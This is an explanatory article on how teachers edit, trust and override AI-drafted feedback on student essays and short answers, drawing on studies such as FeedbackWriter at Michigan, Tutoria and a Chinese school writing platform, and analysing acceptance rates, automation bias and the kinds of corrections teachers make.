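# How teachers edit, trust and override AI-drafted feedback on student writing

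## What happens between the AI's draft and the student's comment

AI-drafted feedback is a comment, score or judgment on student work that a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) produces and a teacher reviews before the student sees it. In this review step, the teacher can accept the draft unchanged, edit its wording or content, or discard it and either write a new comment or send nothing. If the teacher sends a comment, the student sees only the finished version, which may not show how much of it the teacher wrote.

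Teachers have good reason to want AI's help with feedback. In *EFL teachers and feedback fatigue*, Hyland (2025) contrasts the growing demand for detailed, personal feedback with the number of people available to give it. Some 15,000 academics left UK universities between 2014 and 2022, while student numbers rose by more than 400,000. The leading body of US writing teachers tries to limit writing courses to 20 students, and would prefer 15, but courses are rarely that small.

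The first essay-scoring system, Project Essay Grader, dates from 1966, long before language models could comment on student writing. Many scoring programs used features that engineers chose by hand, from word count to measures of coherence (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues, 2024, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*). Later classroom tools such as Grammarly and Pigai, known as automated writing evaluation, flagged grammar and spelling errors but mostly didn't comment on the argument.

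### One paragraph on its way back to the student

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a system called FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan, with 354 students and the 11 teaching assistants who marked their essays. One assignment described a growing taste for oat milk and asked students to analyze a policy, such as a price floor for almond milk. The rubric, or list of criteria for the essay, required students to identify the two milks as "substitutes in consumption", meaning goods that a buyer can use in place of each other. The words "in consumption" matter because economists also speak of substitutes in production, which are goods that a producer could make instead of each other. One student wrote only that the milks were substitutes.

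The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, worked through the rubric one criterion at a time. It first picked out the relevant sentences in the essay. Then it made a rubric judgment, deciding whether the essay met the criterion, and gave a reason. If the essay met the criterion, the model drafted a comment praising it; otherwise, it drafted a question meant to point the student toward the gap without giving away the answer.

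The assistant saw the essay with the relevant sentences highlighted, a checkbox showing the model's judgment, and two suggested comments side by side, one from the model and one that instructors had kept from earlier semesters. The box for the actual comment started empty. To use the model's comment, the assistant had to click it into the box, and could then edit it. The assistant could also ask for another draft, type a new comment, or leave the box blank. Flipping the checkbox switched the suggestion between praise and a question.

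For the almond milk paragraph, an assistant added the cue "What kind of substitutes are they?" to the model's comment. The student received the edited comment through the course website, under the assistant's name, and revised the essay.

Other systems arrange the work differently. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) describe Tutoria, a platform for marking short written answers. The teacher first tags an answer, or parts of it, as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The model then drafts a comment based on the question, the answer and the tag. *AICoFe* (2026) describes a university system in which the teacher composes a comment from the drafts of three different models. A history screen shows how much of the text came from each model and how much the teacher changed it.

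Under these arrangements, leaving a draft unchanged can mean different things. A teacher using Tutoria who does so has mostly accepted the model's wording of a judgment the teacher had already made, while an assistant using FeedbackWriter may also be accepting the model's judgment.

### Score, judgment and wording

The assistant agreed with the almond milk comment's judgment that the paragraph fell short of the criterion, but not with its wording. Its question about how the two milks are related was so general that the student could think the word "substitutes" had already answered it.

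Lu and colleagues note that AI often accepts a plain "substitutes" where instructors would not. In that case, the AI's praise may be friendly and clear, but the teacher still has to override its judgment by replacing it with their own.

Scoring also requires a decision about how to combine the criteria. Bulut and colleagues compared a human rater with two versions of ChatGPT on short Mandarin stories by 30 college students, using the 0-to-6 scale of a US exam. For one story, the newer version gave 3 for completing the task, 2 for delivery and 2 for language use, then averaged these to 2.33 and rounded down to 2. The human rater found much the same faults (disconnected sentences, limited vocabulary, frequent errors) but gave most weight to completing the task and awarded a 3. The human rater was not reviewing ChatGPT's work, but a teacher who received the model's draft could have accepted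 all three of its judgments and still changed the score.

A count of how often teachers "correct the AI" means little unless the reader knows whether they were reviewing scores, rubric judgments or comments. A teacher who never changes a score may rewrite every comment. This problem comes up constantly in the research, much of which covers scores, rubric judgments or comments on short answers. Comparatively little covers comments on essays.

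### Why writing is hard to check

A teacher can check AI marking of a multiplication quiz against an answer key, but an essay may only have a rubric, which people read differently. Before building FeedbackWriter, Lu and colleagues sat with five experienced assistants as they compared their own comments with AI drafts. The assistants shared a rubric and met regularly to discuss it, yet they differed on a criterion that asked for "a thoughtful and well-reasoned solution". One expected a thorough explanation of why the solution would work, while another was satisfied if the student named a solution.

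Disagreement of this kind can also hide a model's weaknesses. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared human and AI marks on physics essays, where the human markers agreed very poorly with one another. With only a marking scheme, the AI gave an average mark of about 54, against a human average of 66. Its average rose to 64 when it was also given five example scripts from across the range of human marks. The AI may have become better at marking, but the paper points out that a model could match the human average and spread by learning what marks usually look like, without learning to tell a good essay from a weak one. A teacher skimming the marks would be unlikely to notice the problem.

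Teachers also have to read the essay to check the AI's draft. They can judge whether a comment is fair by reading the relevant passage, but they have to read the whole essay to check that the draft has missed nothing important. That reading is a large part of the work the draft was supposed to save. In the Michigan trial, assistants spent about as long on grading with AI suggestions as without them, but they wrote more in that time. On first drafts of the first assignment, they gave an average of 10.5 comments per essay with the AI and 6.6 without it.

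Even an accurate comment may be the wrong one to send. Discussing second-language writers in *AI Feedback to L2 Writers*, Hyland (2026) argues that feedback involves choosing what to focus on, how much to say and how to say it. A teacher makes those choices knowing the student's earlier work and progress, while a model has only the current text unless someone supplies the earlier drafts. For example, the teacher has to decide, without an answer key, whether a student who has finally managed a clear paragraph should hear today about its weak ending.

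*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) draws on earlier research, much of it from medicine, which found that the harder an automated system's output is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it too much.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and anchoring

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. The idea comes largely from research on pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) takes from that research a distinction between errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong cue, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no cue. Suppose an AI draft tells a student that her essay lacks a counterargument, when there is one in the fourth paragraph. A teacher who sends that comment without checking the essay makes an error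 of commission. A teacher makes an error of omission if he would normally have caught a misquoted source but misses it because the draft didn't mention it.

Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak when people do not consult contrary evidence within easy reach, as with the teacher who never looked at the fourth paragraph. They call it strong when people know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway, as a teacher would who had read that paragraph and concluded that the AI must know better. Errors that people make because someone has given them an unreasonable workload can fall outside the term. A teacher with 120 essays to return by morning may pass a bad comment without particularly trusting the software.

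Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, giving advice less weight than it deserves because a machine produced it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the standard reference, is about forecasting rather than teaching. In several of its experiments, participants predicted how well business students had done, and chose whether to stake a cash bonus on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake.

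A teacher might see the AI take a student's sarcasm literally and from then on discard its sound comments about citations. The same teacher would probably give a colleague who misread that sentence another chance. This is excessive distrust only if the discarded comments are sound. A teacher who rejects drafts because they are bad, even if that means rejecting most of them, is reviewing well.

Anchoring is being pulled toward a suggested value, whether a person or a machine suggested it. *Are Moderators Moderate?*, by Garry, McCool and O'Neill, reports an experiment on the marking of politics exams. It found that a moderator, who sees the first marker's grade, changes it by less than the amount by which two independent markers differ. With an AI draft, the equivalent would be a teacher who would have given an essay 70, sees a suggested 60, and settles on 64. This may be automation bias, but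 the teacher might have settled on 64 even if a colleague had suggested the 60, in which case the AI source made no difference. Only comparing teachers' responses to the same suggestion from an AI and from a colleague can show which explanation is right.

### What an unchanged draft can mean

Teachers often send AI drafts unchanged (77.8% of the time in the Tutoria records), but Borchers and colleagues warn against reading this as trust. The record looks the same whatever the teacher's reason for leaving the draft alone. The teacher may have read the draft and agreed with it, had misgivings but no time to act on them, or found the comment a little wordy but not worth fixing. The teacher may also have let through a gentler comment than usual because the student was close to giving up. Some teachers may not have read the draft at all.

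The effort of editing is easy to underestimate. Assistants in the Michigan trial rarely asked the model for a second version of a comment, because the first was usually "good enough" and small changes were quicker to make by hand. Teachers who reason this way will also send some comments with flaws they recognize but don't think are worth the effort of correcting.

The meaning of "unchanged" also depends on the interface. In FeedbackWriter, a suggested comment reached the student only if the assistant clicked it into the empty box, so every AI comment that went out involved at least one deliberate act. But the model's rubric judgment stood unless the assistant flipped it, so an untouched checkbox could mean that the assistant had considered the judgment carefully and agreed, or had never looked at it. In interviews, the assistants said they made up their own minds before checking the AI's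 judgment. This suggests that many of the untouched checkboxes reflect real agreement, although people don't always report their own diligence accurately.

Timing might help a little in telling whether a teacher read a comment before sending it. A teacher who sends a long comment two seconds after it appears has probably not read it, but a one-minute pause could mean careful reading or a phone call. Edits are also ambiguous. In a log that records only whether the text changed, the assistant who asked "What kind of substitutes are they?" counts as having altered the AI draft, even though the assistant agreed with the draft's judgment and kept its comment.

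## How often teachers send AI drafts unchanged

A feedback platform usually keeps both the model's draft of each comment and the version the student received. To calculate an acceptance rate, researchers compare the two. They have to decide how similar the texts must be to count as the same, and what total to divide by. Either decision can change the rate substantially, even if teachers' behavior stays the same.

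### Comparing the draft with the comment

The strictest test is exact match, which counts a comment as unchanged only if every character matches the draft. It's easy to compute, but it doesn't distinguish a deleted comma from a complete rewrite. It can also count edits that nobody made, for example if a web form adds a line break when the teacher clicks "send". Borchers and colleagues stripped line breaks from both texts, which removes that problem.

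A less strict test compares meaning. Software called an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers (384 in the Tutoria study), and texts about similar things get similar lists. If we picture each list as an arrow, the cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and is close to 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. Researchers can report the average similarity, or pick a cut-off and count every text that scores above it as the model's work.

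This test allows for small rewordings, but it can also miss large changes in meaning. For example, an embedding model may well place "Your thesis is clear" and "Your thesis is not clear" close together because they have the same topic and nearly the same words, even though the difference would matter a great deal to a student.

### Ten drafts and three acceptance rates

Suppose a platform drafts ten comments for three teachers. Ana has a large class and sends all her drafts unchanged. Ben edits both of his. Chloe dislikes hers and sends none.

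| Teacher | Drafts offered | Sent unchanged | Edited and sent | Discarded, nothing sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Chloe | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The teachers sent six of the platform's ten drafts unchanged, an acceptance rate of 60%. Only eight comments reached students, so unchanged drafts made up 75% of the comments students received. Averaging the three teachers' individual rates gives 33%, because Ana's rate is 100% and the other two teachers' rates are zero.

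All three figures are correct. A developer who wants to know how often the model's work is good enough needs the 60%. A parent who wants to know how much of the feedback is the model's unedited text needs the 75%, and someone interested in the typical teacher needs the 33%. Readers are misled when a report gives one of these figures and they mistake it for another.

The platform could calculate a fourth rate by counting a comment as the model's if its similarity to the draft is above a cut-off, such as 0.75. If Ben only removed a sentence of praise from each draft, both of his comments might score above the cut-off, and the platform could then report that the model wrote all the comments sent.

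### Short answers on Tutoria

In the most direct count, Borchers and colleagues' Tutoria records show that 117 teachers left 1,050 of 1,349 drafts (77.8%) unmodified. Each record pairs a draft with the message the teacher delivered, so the count would exclude drafts that teachers abandoned without sending anything. The 77.8% therefore corresponds to the 75% in the example, not the 60%.

The students had written short answers, not essays, and the feedback drafts averaged 43 words. Some of the records come from Brazilian high school chemistry classes on the periodic table. Others come from an experiment in which university instructors commented on introductory computing answers, and from extracurricular work on topics such as algorithms and computer architecture. The teachers had judged each answer before the model drafted feedback, so accepting a draft mostly meant accepting its wording. A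 draft that includes a verdict on an essay gives the teacher more to disagree with, so there's no good reason to expect teachers to send such drafts unchanged at the same rate.

GPT-4 wrote the drafts at first and DeepSeek-V3 wrote them later, and the researchers didn't analyze the two sets separately. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. Drafts from newer models might need fewer corrections, or they might be longer and need more cutting.

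The final comment was identical to the AI draft in 77.8% of pairs. These unchanged pairs raise the average cosine similarity between drafts and final comments to 0.97, so that average is a poor measure of how much teachers edited. Among the edited comments alone, the average was 0.88.

Short questions tend to produce repetitive comments, but this repetition doesn't explain how often teachers left drafts unchanged. When the researchers kept only one copy of each identical message, 834 remained, and teachers had left 657 of them (78.8%) unchanged, almost the same rate as with duplicates included.

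Two other papers offer some further support. *Empowering Instructors with AI* (Xavier, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 65 university instructors used Tutoria to comment on open-ended answers. The instructors could give detailed, personal feedback in less time, and Borchers and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that teachers often forward AI feedback with little or no change. *Which Feedback Is More Effective?* (Cavalcanti, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a different study, in secondary school chemistry, as finding that teachers largely accepted messages co-written with a model. But the research teams overlap, and the Tutoria records also include a university experiment and high school chemistry classes, so these papers may count some of the same teachers again.

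### A few teachers do most of the editing

Tutoria teachers sent 77.8% of drafts unchanged overall, but they varied widely in how often they edited. Of the 117 teachers, 57 never edited a draft. Half of the teachers edited fewer than 6% of their drafts, a quarter edited more than a third, and the most active tenth edited about two-thirds.

Some of the 57 teachers who never edited a draft might have done so if they had reviewed more. Teachers reviewed an average of 11.5 drafts each, but the number varied greatly, and many must have seen only a handful. A teacher who edits one draft in five, but reviews only three, has about an even chance of leaving all three unchanged (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). She would then appear in the log as someone who never edits.

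At the other end, a few teachers supplied much of the data. The standard deviation for drafts per teacher was 39.6, so at least one teacher must have reviewed more than 140 drafts, over a tenth of the total. One person's habits could have pulled the overall rate up or down, as Ana's did in the example, but the effect here seems to have been small. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives an average editing rate of roughly 20% per teacher, so the acceptance rate would still be near 80% if every teacher counted equally.

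A student's chance of getting a comment that a teacher has reworked therefore depends heavily on who the teacher is. This may be partly because teachers want different things from a comment. Cavalcanti and colleagues asked five teachers to evaluate 450 AI comments on 30 essays in the style of Brazil's national high school exam. The comments came from three kinds of prompt, one plain and two based on well-known theories of feedback. Which kind a teacher preferred depended strongly on how that teacher understood and gave feedback, and no kind was best for everyone. The teachers rated the comments but didn't decide whether to send them. Still, if one teacher likes a draft that another finds irritating, a platform that writes the same way for everyone will lead some teachers to edit much more than others.

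### Long drafts get cut

In Tutoria, the drafts that teachers edited averaged 48 words, compared with 42 for the drafts they sent unchanged. Editing shortened them to an average of 41 words, about the same length as the unchanged drafts.

Borchers and colleagues also sorted the 834 distinct messages by type. A corrective comment tells the student whether the answer is right, or supplies the right answer, with little explanation. A high-information comment adds an explanation, a strategy or a prompt that helps the student check their own work. Of the drafts teachers left unchanged, 58.1% were corrective and 41.9% were high-information. Of those they edited, 59.9% were high-information. The paper's discussion at one point describes the unedited drafts as more often high-information, but its counts show the opposite. By those counts, teachers edited about 28% of high-information drafts and 16%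 of corrective ones.

After teachers edited the drafts, the share of high-information comments fell from 59.9% to 48.0%. Increases in corrective comments and in brief praise or reproach with almost no content offset most of the drop. The shift is modest, a net change of about 21 out of 177 comments, and it depends on coders' judgments about where an explanation begins. It is also unclear whether students benefited. A shorter comment is easier to take in, but the teacher may have cut the sentence that explained the mistake.

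If length and type accounted for most editing, software should be able to predict from the draft alone whether a teacher will change it. The researchers trained several models to do this and tested them on teachers whose records were not in the training data. Otherwise, a model might learn only to recognize the drafts of a teacher who edits everything.

The best model reached an AUC of 0.75, meaning that, given one draft a teacher edited and one a teacher left alone, it would rank the edited draft as more likely to need editing about 75% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.54 to 0.77, so the model might be little better than guessing. The simplest model scored 0.70, and the data don't show that any model was better than the others. A reliable version could flag drafts for closer attention, but this one isn't reliable enough to identify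 drafts a teacher can safely skip.

The models may have predicted poorly because they had no data on the student's answer, the teacher's habits or the time of night, any of which could affect whether a teacher changes a sentence.

### School essays and the 58% figure

By far the largest dataset on essay comments comes from *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It contains 57,954 essays in Chinese by 10,195 students at 120 schools, collected from a school writing platform between May 2023 and July 2025. Each first draft is paired with a revision, so the data cover 28,977 rounds of feedback. The essays were short, averaging about 15 sentences, and the dataset leaves out students who never submitted a revision.

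On this platform, the model graded the student's first draft and wrote suggestions. The teacher saw these next to the essay and could keep, change or remove them, or add others. The student then received the final suggestions and revised the essay.

To work out where each final suggestion came from, the researchers compared it with all the suggestions the model had written for that essay. They counted it as the model's if its cosine similarity to the closest one was above 0.75, and as the teacher's otherwise. By this test, 58.2% of the final suggestions were the model's and 41.8% were the teachers'.

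It's tempting to set 58.2% beside Tutoria's 77.8% and conclude that teachers accept less from AI when they are dealing with essays. The numbers don't support that. Tutoria's rate counts whole comments, while Wang and colleagues count single suggestions, several of which may make up one teacher's feedback. A suggestion that the teacher deleted doesn't appear in the final set at all, so deletions don't lower the 58.2%. And a similarity of 0.75 is a long way from unchanged. The average edited comment on Tutoria scored 0.88 against its draft, which would have been enough to count as the model's work here. (The comparison is loose, since the studies involve different languages and units of text.)

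The test can also count a teacher's idea as the model's. Suppose the model suggests adding more description to an essay, and the teacher ignores the suggestion, reads the essay and writes much the same thing. The log doesn't show whether the teacher came up with the idea independently or kept the model's suggestion.

The share of suggestions that came from teachers varied by topic. Wang and colleagues used keywords to sort the suggestions into categories. Teachers supplied 60.9% of the suggestions about plot, openings and endings, 23.7% of those about content, structure and characters, and only 1.1% of those about morals, choice of material, titles and straying off topic. Teachers may have left morals and titles to the model, or they may rarely have thought these worth a comment and let the model's remarks stand.

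### Where the teachers' 41.8% comes from

Wang and colleagues also measured what they call teacher effort, which is the number of the model's suggestions that the teacher dropped or changed past the threshold, plus the number of suggestions that counted as the teacher's. Effort averaged 3.951 when teachers created feedback from scratch, compared with 0.095, or about one change for every ten sets of feedback, when they modified the model's suggestions.

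The final total probably combines feedback that started from the model's suggestions with feedback that teachers wrote from scratch. Nearly all the teachers' suggestions probably come from the feedback written from scratch, which would explain how they make up 41.8% of the total even though teachers who start from the model's suggestions hardly ever change them.

The arithmetic is plausible. If about four of the model's suggestions survive in each set, similar to the 3.951 for a teacher starting from nothing, teachers would have to write about 41% of all feedback from scratch to produce 41.8% of the suggestions. If six survive, teachers would have to write about half of all feedback from scratch. Wang and colleagues don't report how much feedback fell into each group, so these estimates are reconstructed from their averages and are not their findings.

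It considerably changes what the 58.2% means. Among teachers who started from the model's suggestions, no more than 0.095 suggestions in a set of about four, or a little over 2%, would on average be the teacher's own. This implies that these teachers passed on nearly everything, at least by a test that ignores light rewording. The 58.2% would then mostly reflect how often teachers used the model at all. Wang and colleagues describe the teacher as a gatekeeper who refines what the model produces, but their averages fit better with teachers who either took the whole set or wrote their own.

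It is less clear why some teachers wrote their own feedback. If most of the from-scratch feedback came from teachers who had read the model's suggestions and found them useless, review on this platform was quite severe, but there was very little review if most of it came from teachers who never looked at the suggestions.

The paper also presents the drop from 3.951 to 0.095 as a nearly 40-fold reduction in workload. But the measure counts changes to the feedback, not time spent, so it leaves out the work of reading the essay, reading the suggestions and slightly rewording a suggestion.

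### Students' uptake of the suggestions

Students took up 91.9% of the suggestions classed as the teachers' and 84.7% of those classed as the model's. Wang and colleagues call this difference a "trust premium" for teachers. But they designed the platform so that students couldn't directly tell which suggestions came from teachers and which from the model. Trust in teachers therefore doesn't explain the difference well unless students could guess the source from the style.

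The gap could mean that teachers write better suggestions, but the study can't establish this because it didn't assign suggestions at random. If the teachers' suggestions came mainly from feedback written from scratch, the comparison is partly between different teachers and classes. Teachers who write every comment themselves may also go through the comments in class or insist that students respond to each one. Their students would revise more no matter who wrote the suggestions.

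The teachers' and the model's suggestions also differed in topic, but that doesn't fully explain the gap in uptake. Students took up 93.5% of the teachers' suggestions on sentence expression and transitions, and 79.4% of the model's. The rates were close for plot, openings and endings, at 93.7% and 92.6%.

The researchers detected uptake with software rather than by asking students which suggestions they had followed. The software picked out the sentences that changed between the first draft and the revision, and counted a suggestion as taken up if it was similar enough in meaning to those sentences. A suggestion that mentions the grandmother's kitchen will resemble a revised sentence about that kitchen, even if the student had already planned the revision. But "Use more varied vocabulary" won't closely resemble any particular sentence, even if the student follows it throughout. If teachers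 tend to write more specifically about the essay in front of them, this method would favor their suggestions.

The teachers' suggestions were also not associated with larger gains in teachers' grades than the AI's were. After controlling for student, teacher and task, the estimated gain for each suggestion taken up was 0.005 for both sources. In the model's grades, the estimated gain was slightly larger for teachers' suggestions (0.011) than for the AI's (0.008). To find out whether a teacher's editing makes students more likely to act on a suggestion, researchers would have to randomly assign students to receive either edited or original versions of the same AI suggestions.

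### When comments are optional

Wang and colleagues name growing over-reliance on the model as a risk, but their study doesn't settle whether it happens. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) followed 11 teaching assistants through one semester of a machine learning course at a US university, and their results suggest the opposite. The students' written homework involved applying methods to problems and explaining concepts, so it differs somewhat from essays. But the study records how often teachers leave a draft unused, which the other two datasets mostly can't show.

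The assistants had to grade each answer, but comments were optional. Once an assistant had finished grading, a browser extension showed an AI draft for about half of the answers, chosen at random. It offered 1,410 drafts in total. The assistants commented on 458 of those answers and reported using the draft, edited or not, in 54% of the comments. That is about 248 drafts, or 18% of those offered.

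The usage rate for the same semester is 54% of comments sent or 18% of drafts offered. Both figures include edited drafts, so neither measures how often drafts were sent unchanged. Assistants were also 10.8 percentage points more likely to comment when they had a draft, so some of the 458 comments counted would not exist without one.

Mahinpei and colleagues measured how much the assistants changed the drafts using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, then divides twice its length by the total number of words in the two texts. An assistant who cuts a 40-word draft to 20 words and adds nothing would score 2 × 20 / 60, or 0.67. The average was 0.60, and the researchers conclude that assistants adapted the drafts instead of copying them.

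That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because nearly half of the comments in the average are ones that assistants said they had written without the draft. If these overlapped with the unused draft by 0.2, just from being about the same answer, the comments that did use a draft would need to average about 0.94 for the overall average to be 0.60. At 0.94, most of them would be close to copies. If the unused drafts overlapped by 0.4, the other comments would average 0.77, which would mean real editing. The interviews support some adaptation (one assistant described cutting the drafts down a lot), but the overall average is also compatible with a good deal of copying.

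Graduate assistants used AI drafts more often than undergraduate assistants did (in 82% of their comments, compared with 41%) but rated them less useful (2.79 out of 5, compared with 3.25). The ratings cover every draft the assistants saw, including those for answers they never commented on, so the two measures don't cover exactly the same drafts. Even so, the results suggest that a high acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean satisfaction with the drafts.

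The share of comments that used a draft rose from 60% on the first homework assignment to 78% on the second, then fell to 43% on the third and 34% on the fourth. The assistants also wrote fewer comments as the semester went on, with or without drafts. One said it took extra time to check whether the draft had identified a real mistake. Another sometimes found it faster to grade without a draft because the drafts needed editing. A third stopped reading the drafts toward the end of term, when the priority was to "get this done". The count of unused drafts therefore includes drafts that were never read as well as those that were read and rejected.

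## What teachers correct, reword and reject

A count of changed drafts doesn't distinguish between teachers who think the AI misjudged an essay and those who only dislike a long sentence. The Michigan trial of FeedbackWriter gives more detail because the system separately logged each time an assistant changed a rubric judgment, inserted a suggested comment or asked for a new one.

Lu and colleagues ran the trial from January to April 2025. The 354 students wrote two essays, each with a first and a final draft. The 11 assistants used the AI for one essay and a matching system without AI for the other, and reviewed 703 drafts with the AI. All 11 had earned an A or A+ in the course and completed a semester of training in giving feedback, so they were probably more skilled at both the material and feedback than many people who will use such tools.

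Each essay had about 35 criteria. GPT-4o made a rubric judgment and drafted a comment for each one, and the comment reached the student only if the assistant inserted it. The model was instructed to count a criterion as met only if the essay included every required element and term without mistakes, and to criticize without giving away the answer. Both instructions affected what the assistants later had to fix.

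### Most AI comments went unused

The assistants kept 21,523 of the AI's rubric judgments (88.7%) and corrected 2,747 (11.3%). The number of corrections may be too high, because Lu and colleagues also report an average of 2.83 changed judgments per essay, which over 703 essays comes to about 1,990, or 8% of the judgments. Assistants reversing their own changes can't explain the gap, because that would make the number of changes larger than the number of corrections, not smaller. The paper also counts 24,853 criteria, but the kept and corrected judgments add up to 24,270. It seems safest to say that the assistants overrode the AI on roughly one criterion in ten.

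The logs show only that the assistants left about 88% of the judgments unchanged, though the university's own account, Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, describes this as agreement.

The assistants left 6,121 comments. They inserted an AI suggestion 3,141 times and a stored comment from an earlier semester 1,348 times. If each insertion produced one comment, they wrote the other 1,632, a little over a quarter, from scratch. They edited 806 of the inserted comments, about 18%. Lu and colleagues don't say how many of those 806 came from the AI. Even if all of them did, the assistants sent 74% of the AI comments they used unchanged.

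That is close to the 77.8% of drafts that Tutoria teachers left alone, but here it leaves out a great deal of rejection. FeedbackWriter drafted a comment for every criterion, so the assistants had at least 24,853 AI comments to choose from and used about one in eight. Many of the unused ones praised the student for meeting a criterion, and nobody would want to send 15 of those on one essay. But the assistants also passed over most of the criticism. Going by the average scores the model gave, it judged something like 10,000 criteria unmet, and the assistants inserted about 2,400 of its criticisms. (This is a rough estimate, since the scores give some criteria more weight than others.)

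Sometimes the assistants replaced an AI comment with a stored comment or their own words. But by far the most common response was to decide that the student didn't need the comment and write nothing about that criterion. With AI, the comments on an essay addressed only about 20% of the rubric on average, compared with 17% without it.

The assistants also focused on corrections that affected the result. They changed judgments at least about 2,000 times, but moved the highlighting on the essay only 11 times and asked for a new AI comment 230 times. They had a reason to correct mistaken judgments because they used them to assign scores. The 11 corrections don't mean that the highlighting was nearly perfect, since a badly placed highlight did no harm once an assistant had found the right passage.

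### The drop in corrections on the second essay

The first essay asked students to analyze a policy affecting almond milk or water use. The second asked them to find a news article about a market failure, where a market doesn't produce the best result for society, and to propose a solution. The table shows the average number of actions per student draft.

| Student drafts reviewed with AI | Judgments changed | Stored comments inserted | AI criticisms inserted | AI praise inserted |
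|---|---|---|---|---|
| First essay, first draft (196) | 4.74 | 2.79 | 3.49 | 0.14 |
| First essay, final draft (190) | 4.38 | 0.07 | 4.03 | 0.14 |
| Second essay, first draft (158) | 0.67 | 4.91 | 4.01 | 3.68 |
| Second essay, final draft (159) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

On first drafts, changed judgments fell from 4.74 per essay to 0.67, or from about one criterion in seven to one in fifty. Lu and colleagues credit clearer rubrics. They and the course's instructors had spelled out what an assistant would know from class but a model would lack. For example, "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" became an instruction to explain why deadweight loss exists and to mention that it is quite large. Deadweight loss is the benefit society loses when a market produces too much or too little of something. Given the original wording, a model might count any mention of it as a thorough analysis.

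This explanation is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it. That rewritten criterion belongs to the first essay, where the assistants made most of their corrections, so the rubrics for both essays had been partly rewritten. The instructors did consider the second essay's rubric simpler and better broken down. But the second essay was also a different task, and different assistants reviewed it with the AI because the two groups swapped systems between essays. With only 11 assistants, two or three people's habits could shift the averages considerably.

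The last column of the table suggests that the two groups' habits did differ. The model generated praise for every criterion it judged met on either essay, yet the assistants inserted 0.14 pieces of AI praise per first draft on the first essay and 3.68 on the second. Clearer criteria probably don't explain a jump that large. The second group may have been more willing to use the model's suggestions, and if so, they may also have been less inclined to question its judgments. To isolate the effect of the rubric, researchers would have to give the same assistants the same essays with both the old and new rubric wording.

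### Disagreements over the judgment

An earlier study in the same course, *Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays* (Lu, Mahesh and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of why assistants disagreed with the AI. Its participants were the five experienced assistants who helped design FeedbackWriter. In fall 2024, they graded essays in their usual way. Then, over 20 one-hour sessions, they thought aloud as they compared their own comments with the AI's and described what they would do with each suggestion. The study therefore records what they intended to do, without the pressure of having essays to return.

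The model had trouble with specialized terms that the rubric didn't define. Economists use "demand" for the relationship between a product's price and how much of it people would buy, and "quantity demanded" for the amount they would buy at a given price. If a tax makes water more expensive, people buy less, so the quantity demanded falls but demand doesn't change. The rubric told students to use the two terms correctly, and the model often misjudged whether they had.

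The model could also be too rigid about wording. A student can correctly describe a fall in demand as a curve shifting to the left or as buyers being less willing to pay, but two assistants noticed the model rejecting answers that expressed the required idea in other words. When a criterion had several parts, the model sometimes flagged a missing detail that the assistants considered peripheral.

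At other times the model was too lenient. One criterion concerned the change from a nonbinding to a binding price floor. A price floor is a legal minimum price, and it is binding only if it's above the price the market would otherwise set. A student wrote that the policy imposed a binding minimum wage, and the model counted the criterion as met. The teaching assistant wanted the student to also explain the difference between binding and nonbinding.

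The first of these problems is a plain error, but the last is closer to a difference in standards, and the assistants' own standards varied. In one session, an assistant accepted "alternatives" where a student should have written "substitutes". In another, the same assistant decided to deduct points for it. If the AI had treated the word the same way both times, a log would have recorded one agreement and one override. The 11.3% in the later trial must include some changes of this kind, so it isn't the model's error rate.

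Sometimes the criterion was the problem. Students writing about pollution and similar harms had to explain why the "third party", someone harmed by a trade between other people, has no say in the market. Some students chose animals or the environment as the third party, which made the explanation unnecessary, but a model that follows the rubric will still mark it as missing.

In the trial, assistants said the AI was stricter than they were, and several preferred this. They could check the passage and correct the model if it reported a gap that wasn't there, but they might not notice if it wrongly passed a criterion.

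### Hints, near misses, merged comments and cuts

Lu and colleagues compared the AI comments from the trial with the assistants' edited versions and interviewed the assistants about their choices. The researchers describe the most common types of edit but don't say how many of the 806 edited comments fall under each type.

Assistants often added a hint or pointed to a specific part of the essay. One appended "Hint—it changes the type of good" to an AI question that seemed too open. Others added phrases such as "after the policy" or "when you stated ..." to show the student which part to revise. The AI had highlighted the relevant sentences for the assistant, but its comment didn't necessarily tell the student where to look.

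Assistants also explained why a student had narrowly missed a criterion. For example, one added the question "What kind of substitutes are they?" to the comment on the almond milk essay. Another told a student, "you mention deadweight loss, but fail to really explain what it means."

When a student had misunderstood something basic, assistants merged several comments into one. FeedbackWriter treats each criterion separately, so a student who confuses demand with quantity demanded may fail several criteria and receive several questions, none of which addresses the confusion. In the think-aloud study, one student's essay showed no understanding of how automation relates to labor. The AI suggested mentioning that the two are "substitutes in consumption". The assistant thought this was important but not enough, because a student could add the phrase and still not understand why a firm would replace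 workers with machines. They wanted to guide the student through how the demand for automation shifts.

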